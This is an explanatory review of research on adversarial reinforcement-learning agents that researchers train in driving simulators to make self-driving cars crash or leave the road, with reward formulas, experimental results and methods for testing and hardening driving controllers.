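# Adversarial driving agents that force collisions or push the ego vehicle off the road

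## What an adversarial driving agent is and how it is trained

An adversarial driving agent is a simulated road user that researchers train to make a self-driving car fail. The attacking car is called the adversary, and the car under attack is called the ego vehicle, or in some papers the victim, the protagonist or the player. Both move inside a simulator, a program that updates each vehicle's position many times per simulated second based on its steering, braking and acceleration. Failure usually means a collision, but it can also mean that the ego vehicle leaves the drivable area, the part of the map where a vehicle may legally and physically drive.

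*Adversarial Driving Behavior Generation Incorporating Human Risk Cognition for Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation* (2023) describes a two-lane road with three cars. The ego vehicle comes up behind a slow car and is about to change lanes, while the adversary travels straight ahead at high speed. The slow car is a background vehicle, a term for any simulated vehicle other than the ego, hostile or not. The adversary observes its distance to the ego along and across the road and the speeds of both cars, then chooses its own acceleration. The rule that turns this observation into an action is its policy, usually a neural network. The adversary also receives a reward, a number that training tries to maximize, with a large gain if it collides with the ego and a penalty if it does not. Over many runs, reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) shifts the policy towards the accelerations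 that earned more reward, so the crash does not need to be scripted.

The scene has to run in closed loop, meaning that the vehicles react to each other during the simulation, because a recorded car cannot speed up when the ego vehicle hesitates. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) uses a typical setup: an ego vehicle controlled by a planner whose internals the adversary cannot access, one designated adversary, other cars that follow a standard car-following formula, and non-vehicle road users that replay recorded movements.

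### Why researchers build them

Crashes are rare in ordinary traffic, so they are also rare in a simulator that reproduces it. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020) calculated from government statistics that the United States had one police-reported crash for about every 0.48 million miles driven in 2018 and one fatal crash for about every 96 million. They built two lane-change controllers, one from hand-written rules about acceptable gaps and one by reinforcement learning. Both completed more than 99% of their lane changes in simulated traffic whose starting gaps came largely from recordings made in Ann Arbor, Michigan. With so few failures, a tester can run many trials and learn little about how either controller fails. Recorded traffic also stays the same whichever car is under test, and the test includes only dangers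 that occurred in the recordings.

The same shortage of dangerous runs affects training. Reinforcement learning normally maximises average reward, and Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019) point out in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* that the average can stay high despite a heavy penalty for failure, because those runs are so rare.

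*KG-ASG* (2026) reviews methods that learn patterns of risk from crash records, pre-crash trajectories and moments when a self-driving system disengaged. Other methods search for dangerous scenarios directly. *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2022) defines the task as choosing a distribution of scenarios that maximises the expected value of a risk measure, computed on what the self-driving system does in them. Its example measures include the collision rate and the distance driven off the road, so the definition covers both kinds of failure. An adversarial policy is one way to do this search. Some other methods look for dangerous starting positions and speeds and then let the scene run, whereas an adversary chooses an action at every step in response to what the ego vehicle has just done.

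Researchers use these agents to find failures in a driving model and to make the model more robust against them. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving* (2021) covers both uses. To find failures, researchers leave the ego unchanged and collect crashes for developers to study. In adversarial training, they train or retrain the ego in traffic that contains adversaries, which produces a different driving model.

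Testing and training put different demands on the attack. A tester can discard crashes that the ego had no way to avoid, but *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) warns that training on such situations lowers task completion and efficiency in normal traffic. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, explicitly distinguish searching for failures from estimating an accident rate. The adversary changes how often dangerous manoeuvres occur, so crashes in 90 of 100 hostile runs are almost no evidence of how often the ego would crash per mile on a real road.

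### The Markov game and the frozen ego

The usual mathematical description of the scene is a Markov game. For two players it consists of:

- a set of states $s$, here the positions, speeds and headings of the vehicles;
- a set of actions for each player, $u_{ego}$ and $u_{adv}$, such as throttle and steering;
- a transition rule $P(s' \mid s, u_{ego}, u_{adv})$, which gives the probability of each next state;
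- a reward for each player at each step;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and the current actions. Each player seeks a policy that maximises the expected sum of its rewards, with the reward at step $t$ multiplied by $\gamma^t$. Chen and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99, so a crash a hundred steps ahead counts about 37% as much as a crash now.

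If both players learn at once, neither has a fixed problem to solve, because the best way to attack depends on how the ego drives, and the ego's driving keeps changing. Rahmani and colleagues call this non-stationarity and count it among the main difficulties of training several driving agents together. The game-theoretic solution is an equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only its own. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) notes that at least one equilibrium exists when one player's gain is exactly the other's loss and the sets of states and actions are finite. Neural networks that control continuous speeds and steering angles do not fully meet these conditions, and knowing that an equilibrium exists gives little help in finding it.

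Freezing the ego removes the difficulty. If the ego's policy $\pi_{ego}$ does not change while the adversary trains, its behaviour can be folded into the transition rule:

$$P_{frozen}(s' \mid s, u_{adv}) = \sum_{u_{ego}} \pi_{ego}(u_{ego} \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, u_{ego}, u_{adv})$$

(For continuous actions the sum becomes an integral.) The adversary's action is the only action left on the left-hand side. For the adversary, the ego is now part of the environment, as road friction is, and the game reduces to a Markov decision process, the single-agent problem that most reinforcement learning algorithms are designed to solve. Chen and colleagues make this reduction and then apply a standard algorithm for continuous control. The ego need not be a neural network. In *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, 2019), it is a fixed set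 of rules such as "stop at a red light". This kind of training doesn't require access to the ego's inner workings, only the ability to run it and observe what it does.

The simplification has limits. The adversary learns to exploit the weaknesses of one particular driver, so its attacks may no longer work once developers change that driver. If the ego remembers earlier moments, the state has to include that memory, or the formula above is only approximate. The problem also has a single learner only if there is one adversary or if several are treated as one agent, because separate learners would still be playing a game among themselves. Chen and colleagues treat three hostile cars that surround the ego as one agent with a shared reward.

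### What the adversary maximises

Most of the rewards in this literature are variations on one objective. The adversary's policy should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \left(-R_{ego} + a\,R_{adv}\right)\right]$$

where $R_{ego}$ is the ego's reward at step $t$, $R_{adv}$ is a reward for the adversary's own driving, and $a$ is a weight that the researcher picks. $R_{adv}$ is the personal reward. It may pay the adversary for reaching a destination or staying in its lane, or fine it for breaking traffic rules.

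When $a = 0$, the adversary gains exactly what the ego loses, so the game is zero-sum. When $a > 0$, the adversary has its own objectives, so its gains need not equal the ego's losses and the game is general-sum.

In the zero-sum version, the adversary loses nothing by crashing, so it can drive straight into the ego. Chen and colleagues regard such crashes as uninformative because they are probably infrequent on real roads. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) adds that a purely zero-sum adversary has an incentive to create situations that no driver could solve, and that an ego trained in them may become far too cautious or learn nothing useful.

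In Chen and colleagues' experiment, raising $a$ makes illegal collisions less rewarding for the adversary. The ego receives 100 for completing a lane change, loses 50 for a collision, and otherwise collects a tenth of its speed at each step. An adversary that breaks a traffic rule loses 50 multiplied by $a$. If it rams the ego illegally and is penalized once, it gains 50 from the ego's loss and loses $50a$. At $a = 0.1$ it keeps 45. At $a = 1$ it keeps nothing, which is no better than holding the ego at a standstill, so a collision is worth causing only if the adversary can do it legally. Consistent with this, the crash rate in simulation fell as $a$ rose, and at $a = 0.1$ the car behind learned to accelerate suddenly into the ego even though it would have been at fault.

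If $a$ is large enough, the adversary looks after its own driving and hardly attacks. The formula does not determine what value to use. Chen and colleagues chose 1 because the resulting behaviour seemed to them neither too aggressive nor too timid, and they suggest that the choice deserves more study. Their value does not carry over to other papers, because it depends on the scale of both rewards. Wachi instead multiplies the adversarial reward by a weight $\alpha$ and adds it to the personal reward, so a larger weight makes the agent more hostile.

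The term $-R_{ego}$ makes the adversary pursue whatever the ego's reward penalises, which might be a collision, a departure from the road or merely slow progress. A rule-based ego has no reward, so Wachi simply records whether the ego failed, then divides the credit among the adversaries' actions.

Some recent work keeps the zero-sum game but restrains the adversary in other ways. In *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), the adversary minimises the ego's return while staying close to a reference model of how vehicles move. The limit on how far it may depart from that model is set in terms of KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. This constraint has much the same effect as a personal reward for driving like the reference model.

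### From disturbing forces to hostile cars

The idea came from robotics. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) wanted control policies that would still work despite differences between a simulator and the real world, for example when a walking robot learns on carpet and then has to cross ice. They reasoned that such differences act on the robot like extra forces, so they trained a second agent to apply forces where they would do the most damage. This agent pushed on the feet of a simulated walker, or on the centre of a pendulum that the first agent had to keep upright.

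The robot and the adversary played a zero-sum game and trained in turns. The robot's policy improved for a number of rounds while the adversary's stayed fixed, then the reverse. Each half of the cycle is therefore an ordinary one-agent problem, although the opponent changes from one half to the next. The adversary's force was capped because, as Pinto and colleagues note, an unreasonably strong adversary could always prevent the robot from doing its task. Even with no adversary present, the resulting policies earned a higher average reward than conventionally trained ones on four of the five tasks. On the pendulum, the easiest task, the two did about equally well.

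Ma and colleagues applied the method to driving, but without a second car. The ego vehicle keeps or changes lanes on an empty three-lane road while the adversary perturbs its acceleration and steering by up to 20% of the maximum of each. In the zero-sum version, the adversary nearly always used the full 20%. Some ego agents became too conservative, some never recovered from early failures, and some adapted to that one predictable disturbance and handled others poorly. Ma and colleagues therefore rewarded the adversary for staying below the limit. This reward is the $R_{adv}$ term in the general objective.

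The next step was to give the adversary its own vehicle. It can then no longer alter the ego's controls and has to affect the ego through traffic, by closing a gap, blocking a lane or making contact. It also loses the natural cap on its strength. A disturbance can be limited to 20% of the steering range, but a car with ordinary brakes and throttle can always ram another one. That may be why the personal reward, a refinement in Ma and colleagues' experiment, matters so much once the adversary drives. Attacks on sensor readings, such as the altered observations that the ego receives in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), differ because the adversary corrupts what the ego perceives and doesn't need another car to drive dangerously.

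### The 2023 sorting of earlier work

*Zero-shot Transfer Learning of Driving Policy via Socially Adversarial Traffic Flow* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2023) traces the same path from disturbing forces to hostile cars and sorts five earlier works by the failure the adversary tries to cause. Four train the adversary to collide with the ego vehicle: Ren and colleagues (2020), Chen and colleagues, Sharif and Marijan (2021) in *Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Policies*, and Huang and colleagues. Huang and colleagues also try to force the ego out of drivable areas, as does Wachi.

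Zhang and colleagues also highlight work by Wachi and by Chen and colleagues that relaxes the zero-sum assumption by rewarding adversaries for driving sensibly themselves. Huang and colleagues relax it by giving their adversary a higher reward when a capable driver could have handled the situation. Zhang and colleagues doubt that these changes go far enough, because they think even a law-abiding adversary disturbs the ego vehicle too strongly to prepare it for unfamiliar traffic. They designed their own method to address this problem.

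The sorting is useful, but two of its entries need correcting. The Sharif and Marijan preprint it cites has since been retitled and become a comparison of driving algorithms; the adversarial cars are in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving*. The off-road label also fits Wachi's work loosely. He writes that failure means a collision "in most cases", and the adversaries in his driving experiment aim to make the ego have an accident or arrive very late. In his illustrated example, the ego hits a rock and the adversary hits nothing. The ego may well have left the road first, but the experiment counts the accident, not the departure from the road.

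## Rewarding one adversary for causing a collision

The simplest collision-seeking adversary is a single car with a hand-written reward. Researchers often do not reverse the sign of the ego vehicle's own reward. They pay the adversary directly for contact, in a form such as

$$r_t = B\,\mathbf{1}[\text{hits ego}] - P\,\mathbf{1}[\text{hits anything else}] + k\,S_t$$

$\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ equals 1 at a step where the event happens and 0 otherwise. $B$ is the reward for the collision, and $P$ is the penalty for crashing into a wall or another car on the way to the ego. $S_t$ is a shaping term, a smaller reward at every step that rises as the adversary gets closer to the ego, and $k$ sets its weight.

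### Why a payment on impact is rarely enough

If the adversary receives a reward of 1 for hitting the ego and 0 otherwise, it has little to learn from early in training. An untrained network drives almost at random, so most of its runs end without a collision. A near miss gets the same reward as driving away, so the learning algorithm can't tell that it was closer to a collision. When a crash does happen, discounting weakens the signal. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 300 steps is worth only about 0.05 at the start. The algorithm also has to work out which of the many actions before the crash led to it.

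Kulkarni, Zhang and Behl (2024), in *CRASH*, tested a collision reward on its own in a simulated two-lane highway with one ego vehicle and one adversary. The adversary could start in any of eight positions around the ego. When it always started behind and to the left, it quickly learned to speed up and ram the ego from the rear. Learning slowed sharply as they added starting positions, and they concluded that the collision reward alone could not teach an attack that works from all eight.

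They then added two shaping terms based on time to collision, which is the gap between the cars divided by the speed at which the gap is changing. One term applies along the road and the other across it. Each is positive when the adversary approaches the ego and negative when it moves away, and its size never exceeds 1. The best of the three weightings they report was

$$r_t = 400\,r_c + 4\,r_x + r_y$$

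where $r_c$ is 1 on impact, $r_x$ is the term along the road and $r_y$ the term across it. The balance matters because an impact ends the run. If shaping pays too well, an adversary can earn more by staying near the ego than by hitting it. Here shaping pays at most 5 per step, so a crash is worth 80 steps of perfect approach.

*VCAT* (2024) instead gives the adversary an extra reward, called curiosity, for reaching unfamiliar situations. In two of the three test scenarios, a standard algorithm called DDPG settled on a narrow kind of attack, a problem known as mode collapse, while the adversary trained with curiosity did not. In the third, DDPG caused slightly more crashes than the adversary trained with curiosity.

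Rewarding the adversary only for collisions can still work if the ego vehicle is easy to hit. Doreste, Biagiola and Tonella (2024), in *Adversarial Testing with Reinforcement Learning*, point out that Sharif and Marijan used such a reward. They suggest it was enough because the ego had never encountered the adversary during training.

### A racing benchmark and a formal specification

Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles*, wanted to compare collision-avoidance systems under the worst possible attack, because random or scripted obstacles can miss the situations in which a particular system fails. Their reward is very plain:

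$$r_t = 200\,\eta - d$$

Here $\eta$ is 1 on a collision and $d$ is the distance between the adversary and the ego vehicle. The reward penalizes distance at every step, which encourages the adversary to close in quickly and gives it no benefit for hovering nearby.

Behzadan and Munir trained adversaries against two fixed drivers in TORCS, a racing simulator, with other computer-driven cars on the track. One driver was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and the other was Olethros, a bot that plans ahead using a model of the car's motion. The adversary needed to know its distance to the ego vehicle but didn't need access to the ego's controller. Averaged over 100 runs, it took 22.44 seconds to hit Olethros and 51.31 seconds to hit the neural network. Training against Olethros also took fewer episodes, about 470 compared with 890. They concluded that the neural network was more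 resilient to direct collisions in this environment.

Their other measure, the adversary's total reward, supports the opposite conclusion. It was higher against the neural network, at 15,400 compared with 13,900, which they interpret as weaker robustness. Under the published formula, neither total could come from a single reward of 200. The adversary must have received that reward at dozens of steps, perhaps by staying in contact, so the time to collision is easier to interpret. They also did not show that either attacker was optimal. Each was the best that one training procedure found, and a stronger attack might reverse the ranking.

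Behzadan and Munir also defined reward functions for two attacks that they did not test. The first rewards the adversary when the ego vehicle hits something else and penalises the adversary if it is in a collision itself. The second rewards the adversary for drawing the ego vehicle onto a chosen path.

Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents*, wanted to avoid writing rewards by hand, which they call error-prone. They start from a rule for correct driving in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time. For a car that follows another, the rule is

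$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,T]}\,(d \ge d_{safe})$$

The rule requires the distance $d$ to be at least $d_{safe}$ at every moment from 0 to $T$. The logic also gives each run a score, called robustness, that measures how far the run was from breaking the rule. Under the usual definition, the score here is the smallest value of $d - d_{safe}$ during the run, which is negative if the ego broke the rule. If the adversary obeyed its own rules, such as a speed limit, it receives the negative of this score as its reward. If it broke one, it receives a penalty that grows with the importance of that rule.

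The adversary receives its reward only at the end of the run, and the amount depends on how small the gap became. A run in which the gap shrank to one metre above the limit gets a higher reward than one in which it never fell below ten. The algorithm can therefore compare attacks before any of them succeeds, which it could not do if only collisions were rewarded.

Qin and colleagues tested three hand-written controllers for the ego vehicle in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The controllers stayed fixed, and the adversary observed speeds and distances but not the controllers' code.

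- In the cruise-control test, the adversary drove ahead of the ego and chose among three accelerations. It made the ego break the distance rule in about 55% of runs. The required distance was 4.7 metres between front bumpers and the car was 4.54 metres long, so breaking the rule nearly always meant contact.
- In the merging test, the adversary moved into the ego's lane from the left. It caused collisions in 71% of runs after 106 training episodes and in 76% after 371. Qin and colleagues required it to be ahead of the ego when it merged, because otherwise it could always hit the ego from the side.
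- In the traffic-light test, the adversary led the ego towards a yellow light and crossed legally. The ego braked too late and was still in the junction when the light turned red. The success rate was 64% after 247 episodes.

The traffic-light failure involved no collision, so a reward for collisions would not target it. A reward derived from a rule can target any failure that the logic can express.

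Qin and colleagues also wanted adversaries that testers could reuse after changing the ego or the starting positions. They prove that a fully trained adversary's success carries over to a new starting state if its expected discounted reward is close enough to its value in the old state. If the two values differ by less than $\delta$, the final score falls by at most $\delta/\gamma^T$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\gamma^T$ is about 0.37 for a run of 100 steps but only 0.00004 for a run of 1,000, so the values must be very close for the guarantee to be useful in long runs. In the cruise-control test, they found further failures among starting states whose values differed by less than 0.0000065.

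The evidence that a trained adversary can be reused against a changed ego comes from a pursuit game on a grid. An adversary trained on a 4-by-4 grid caught the ego from 68% of starting positions when the ego moved two cells at a time and, without retraining, from 72.5% when it moved three or four. On a 10-by-10 grid, its success rate fell to 9%, compared with 0.3% for a random adversary. The driving tests covered new starting positions but not modified controllers.

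### The PAIN reward, term by term

Gupta, Coleman and Siegel (2020), in *Towards Safer Self-Driving Through Great PAIN (Physically Adversarial Intelligent Networks)*, wrote a much more detailed reward by hand. Their ego, the protagonist, drives a 1.4-kilometre route in CARLA. The adversary starts some distance ahead, facing the protagonist, and has a planned route to the protagonist's starting point. It is meant to cause a violent impact, which Gupta and colleagues express as maximising its own peak acceleration through a collision. Its reward has six terms:

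$$R^A = R_v + R_{col} + R_{dis} - R_{cross} + R_{goal} - R_{st}$$

- **Speed.** $R_v = r_2\,\frac{v}{v_{max}}(\cos\theta - \sin\theta)$, where $v$ is the adversary's speed and $\theta$ is the angle between its motion and the lane. This term pays for speed along the lane, which makes a head-on impact harder, and penalises speed across it. It drops to zero above $v_{max}$.
- **Collision.** $R_{col}$ is $+r_{10}$ for hitting the protagonist and $-r_7$ for hitting anything else.
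- **Distance.** $R_{dis} = r_9\,(1 - D/d)$, where $D$ is the distance to the protagonist and $d$ is a constant. The term is positive when the cars are closer than $d$ and negative when they are further apart.
- **Route.** $R_{cross} = r_8\,(2e/w)^2$, where $e$ is the adversary's distance from its planned route and $w$ is the width of the road. The penalty applies only when $e$ exceeds a tolerance, so the adversary can swerve to attack but loses reward if it strays towards roadside obstacles.
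- **Progress.** $R_{goal}$ pays the adversary for getting closer to the protagonist's starting point, with a bonus for arriving.
- **Steering.** $R_{st} = r_4\,s^2$ penalises a large steering angle $s$.

The numbered $r$ constants are positive weights, chosen so that hitting the protagonist is the top priority.

Without the route, progress and steering reward terms, the adversary learned to circle in the road at top speed and block the protagonist's way, since the remaining terms didn't require it to travel anywhere. Gupta and colleagues note that this would give a high hit rate but less varied data than other strategies. A tester who looked only at the collision rate would prefer this adversary, even though its crashes are much the same.

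The adversary chooses its actions using only four successive forward-camera images, simplified so that objects appear as grey shapes, and its own motion and previous controls. The simulator uses the adversary's distance to the ego to calculate the reward, but the adversary's network does not receive that distance. Both cars start with copies of a network that had learned to drive the route alone, and both keep learning. The ego also keeps learning in the minimax training that Ren and colleagues use.

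Gupta and colleagues ran 100 attacks on each of three protagonists. The adversary hit the original 22 times, a version from 243,000 training episodes 34 times, and a version from 353,000 episodes 28 times. The researchers attribute the higher rates to the adversary's practice against the retrained cars. With only 100 attacks on each, chance could account for some of the differences.

The retrained cars did better around cars that were not attacking them. With 50 ordinary cars driving around the town, the original covered 95% of the route in 23% of runs, and the version with the longest training did so in 61%. With five stationary cars in the way, the share rose from 4% to 22%. On an empty road, all three versions finished every run.

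However, the original had trained only on an empty road. Training with a harmless second car might also have taught it to avoid vehicles, but Gupta and colleagues did not test this. Their result shows that training with a hostile car was better than training with no other car, but not whether the hostility itself helped.

### Attacking and retraining on the highway

With the shaped reward, the adversary in *CRASH* hit a rule-based ego in 97% of runs and a learned one in 90%. The ego's policy was fixed during each attack phase, and the adversary received the exact position, heading and speed of both cars. Chen and colleagues had found a larger difference in hostile traffic, where the rule-based lane changer mostly got stuck while the learned one crashed. The rules may have been safer there because a car can avoid danger by waiting to change lanes, but waiting gives little protection on a highway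 where the other car can ram it from behind.

Kulkarni and colleagues count any contact between the two cars as a success, whoever is at fault. They acknowledge that some collisions are more informative than others and plan to reward crashes in which the ego vehicle is clearly to blame. Under the current definition, a 97% crash rate mostly measures how well the adversary can hit another car.

They also retrained the learned ego against the frozen adversary, trained a new adversary against the improved ego, and repeated this for five cycles. The first adversary hit the original ego in 86% of runs and the retrained ego in 40%. The second adversary hit that retrained ego in 87%. After five cycles, the ego crashed in 20% of runs against the newest adversary but in 58% to 62% against the four older ones. Each round of retraining taught the ego to handle its latest opponent, but it forgot much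 of what it had learned earlier.

To reduce the forgetting, Kulkarni and colleagues kept every earlier opponent and drew from them at random during training. The ego's average crash rate against all five adversaries fell from 64% to 38%, a drop of 26 percentage points that their abstract reports as "26%". They also tried choosing strong opponents more often, using a rating system borrowed from chess, but the average crash rate rose from 56% to 58%. They tested the ego only against adversaries from the training process, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform in ordinary traffic or against a new kind of attack.

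Doreste and colleagues used the same simulator and a similar two-lane highway, but tried to prevent uninformative crashes. Their adversary always starts in front, and the run ends if the ego overtakes, so the adversary cannot learn to ram the ego from behind. The adversary observes the positions and speeds of both cars. It starts with a copy of the ego's network so that it can already drive. A tester therefore needs access to that network to follow the same procedure. The ego's network is frozen throughout the attack.

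The adversary's reward adds an attack term to the speed and right-lane rewards that the ego itself was trained on. The attack term depends on what the two cars are doing:

- If the adversary is pulling away from the ego, it loses an amount equal to the difference in speed, plus 0.01.
- If the cars are moving sideways relative to each other, it loses a third of the difference in sideways speed. The penalty is smaller because the adversary may need to change lanes to attack.
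- If the adversary is getting closer in the same lane, it gains $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the distance between the cars.

When the adversary causes a collision, it receives a bonus equal to 10% of the reward it has accumulated during the run. Doreste and colleagues avoided a large fixed bonus because sudden big rewards can destabilise learning. They intended the reward for good driving to discourage reckless attacks that the ego vehicle could not avoid.

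The published formula can give an adversary more total reward for staying ahead of the ego than for crashing. Staying ahead at the same top speed earns nearly 1 per step, for up to 30 steps. Crashing after three steps, the typical length of a successful attack, earns at most about 6.6, including the bonus. The adversary learned to crash anyway, perhaps because discounting gave later rewards little weight.

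It caused a collision in 95% of runs, compared with 39% for a car that chose its actions at random and 1% for an ordinary rule-based car. The cars start only 0.5 to 2 metres apart, so erratic driving alone causes many crashes. Kulkarni and colleagues report no random baseline, so it is hard to tell how much of their adversary's success came from learning.

When Doreste and colleagues retrained the ego against the frozen adversary, it avoided every collision. This suggests the earlier crashes were avoidable, at least by a driver that expected the attack. The ego slowed to the minimum speed of 20 metres per second, which the adversary also settled at, so the gap between them never closed. On a real road, the car in front could brake to a standstill. Doreste and colleagues accept that driving slowly for no reason lowers driving quality, and suggest a smaller collision penalty if the ego should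 take more risk.

### Making the ego crash while the adversary stays safe

Later reward designs depend more on which vehicles crash and how. *Dynasto* (2026), also set on a two-lane highway, keeps the shaping term for distance but gives the final bonus only if a formal test classifies the collision as valid. Other recent work develops Behzadan and Munir's untested idea of an adversary that causes a crash without being part of it.

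Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025), in *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the adversary a reward of 1 if only the ego crashes, 0.5 if both crash, and −1 if only the adversary crashes. Ramming the ego therefore earns half as much as making it hit something else. The reward has no shaping term. Because successful attacks are scarce, they save runs in which the ego failed and use them to balance the training data.

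The agents drive on a four-lane highway and observe the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. The ego first trains among rule-based cars and is then frozen while the adversary trains. Finally, a more robust ego trains in traffic that contains the frozen adversary. The original ego earned less reward under attack, and the robust one earned more and lasted longer in a test averaged over 100 runs.

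Srinivasan and colleagues report rewards and run lengths but no collision rates, which makes the attack hard to judge. The ego vehicle receives 0.5 per step for driving fast, 0.3 for keeping to the right-hand lane and −1 for a collision, so its total reward can fall because it crashed or because the adversary slowed it down.

Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, use reinforcement learning to find runs that break a formal rule, which they call falsification. The adversary drives in front of several rule-based cars and succeeds only if two of them come too close to each other while it stays safe itself. It gets one reward for success and another for failure at the end of the run, and smaller rewards along the way for moving forward and driving fast. Chang (2026), in *Interpretable Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*,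 explains that the smaller rewards are meant to help it discover unusual paths. A reward for closing distance, as in the earlier designs, would draw the adversary towards the contact it must avoid.

The adversary senses its surroundings through simulated lidar, which measures distances with laser beams, and controls its steering and acceleration continuously. It needs no access to the other cars' controllers, which are fixed rules for following and changing lanes. Chang also reports that the trained adversary still worked when the cars started in positions it had not seen, but gives no figures.

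Chang and colleagues compared their method with cross-entropy search, which samples attacks from a template and gradually concentrates on the more successful ones. They ran 1,000 simulations with each method and averaged the results over four repetitions. The two scenarios were a single-lane platoon, a line of cars following each other, and a multi-lane highway.

| Scenario and measure | Cross-entropy search | Reinforcement learning |
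|---|---|---|
| Platoon: failures found | 528 | 104 |
| Platoon: seconds per simulation | 3.6 | 7.3 |
| Platoon: discrepancy (lower is better) | 0.111 | 0.094 |
| Platoon: dispersion (lower is better) | 0.954 | 0.903 |
| Platoon: risk (higher is better) | 0.174 | 0.113 |
| Multi-lane: failures found | 118 | 155 |
| Multi-lane: seconds per simulation | 2.2 | 7.2 |
| Multi-lane: discrepancy (lower is better) | 0.092 | 0.147 |
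| Multi-lane: dispersion (lower is better) | 0.852 | 0.830 |
| Multi-lane: risk (higher is better) | 0.233 | 0.402 |

On the multi-lane road, reinforcement learning found about 31% more failures than cross-entropy search from the same number of simulations, but each simulation took more than three times as long. If the simulations run one after another, cross-entropy search finds about 193 failures per hour and reinforcement learning about 77. In the platoon, cross-entropy search found far more failures, both per simulation and per hour. Chang and colleagues think its template suited that scenario. They also made their simulation software faster, by 83% on the smallest of three maps but only 6% on the largest.

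Discrepancy and dispersion measure how varied the failures are across features such as which cars collided and how often hard acceleration or, on the multi-lane road, hard steering occurred. Discrepancy measures how evenly the failures are spread, and dispersion measures how large the gaps between them are. Reinforcement learning gave somewhat better coverage in the platoon. On the multi-lane road, its dispersion was slightly better, but its discrepancy was clearly worse. Its advantage there was in risk, a score based on how close the cars came, how hard they braked and how fast they were moving at impact.

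Chang and colleagues also say that reinforcement learning found more realistic failures. They measure realism by how far the adversary's driving departs from that of a non-hostile car. With reinforcement learning, the average departure was 0.883 compared with 1.067 in the platoon, and 0.009 compared with 0.087 on the multi-lane road. The standard deviations were between 0.15 and 0.77, larger than the differences, so four repetitions are too few to support the claim. The better-supported gain is that the adversary found its manoeuvres, including some that use steering, without a template.

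## Several adversaries and the division of credit for a crash

Most of the adversaries described so far attack alone. Real crashes can involve more cars, as when one brakes while another blocks the lane the driver would have swerved into. Researchers can recreate such situations by putting several adversaries in a scene, but this makes training harder. If every adversary earns a reward when the ego fails, they can all drive at it together. The ego will almost certainly crash, and a developer learns nothing because no change to the ego's driving would have helped.

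It is also unclear which car should receive the reward. Suppose two cars trap the ego while a third is at the far end of the road. If all three receive the same reward, the third learns to repeat whatever it happened to be doing. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each car and each action contributed to the crash.

Wachi's FailMaker (2019) addresses both problems and two others. Its rule-based ego has no reward, so the adversaries receive feedback on whether the ego failed only at the end of a run. A well-built ego also seldom fails, so most of the early training data comes from runs without a failure.

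### Personal reward and the search for contributors

In FailMaker, adversary $i$ receives at step $t$

$$r_i^t = \hat r_i^t + \alpha\,\bar r_i^t$$

where $\hat r_i^t$ is its personal reward, $\bar r_i^t$ is its adversarial reward and $\alpha$ sets the balance. In the driving experiment, the personal reward depends on the adversary's speed and how closely it follows a reference path down the road. An adversary that rams the ego gives up some of this reward.

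After each run in which the ego fails, FailMaker looks for the adversaries that contributed:

1. It re-runs the simulation with the ego and one adversary at a time. An adversary that makes the ego fail alone is a class 1 contributor.
2. It sets those adversaries aside and re-runs the simulation with each pair of the remaining ones. If a pair makes the ego fail, both are class 2 contributors.
3. It continues with larger groups up to a size $K$ that the researcher chooses.

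Adversaries outside these classes receive only their personal reward. With ten adversaries and groups of up to two ($K = 2$), the search needs at most 55 runs: 10 single and 45 paired. If two adversaries are class 1 contributors, only 28 pairs remain and the total falls to 38. Allowing groups of three could add 120 runs. Wachi argues that a small $K$ is enough in practice because traffic accidents arise from interactions among a few cars. However, when $K = 2$, no adversary receives an adversarial reward for a failure that requires three of them.

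### Spreading the reward over time

FailMaker then decides which of a contributor's actions to reward. It assumes that the important ones happened close to the ego, and gives each step a weight

$$g_i^t = e^{-b\,d_i^t}$$

where $d_i^t$ is the distance between adversary $i$ and the ego and $b$ is a positive constant. Among the contributors in the lowest class found, the one that came closest to the ego is the main contributor. It receives a total adversarial reward of 1, divided among its steps in proportion to their weights.

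Suppose $b = 0.1$ and the main contributor is 20, 10 and 5 metres from the ego at three successive steps. The weights are $e^{-2} = 0.135$, $e^{-1} = 0.368$ and $e^{-0.5} = 0.607$, which add up to 1.110, so the steps receive about 12%, 33% and 55% of the reward. With $b = 1$, the last step would receive more than 99%, and with $b = 0.01$ each would receive roughly a third. The right value of $b$ depends on the distances and their units.

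FailMaker divides every other contributor's weights by the main contributor's total, then multiplies the result by a factor that falls as the class number rises. In Wachi's simpler experiment, this factor was 1 for class 1 and 0.9 for class 2. A second class 1 adversary that was 20, 15 and 10 metres away at the same three steps would receive about 0.65 in total. The main contributor would still receive 1, so help from another adversary does not reduce its credit. Wachi found that the adversaries may obstruct each other if the factor is too small.

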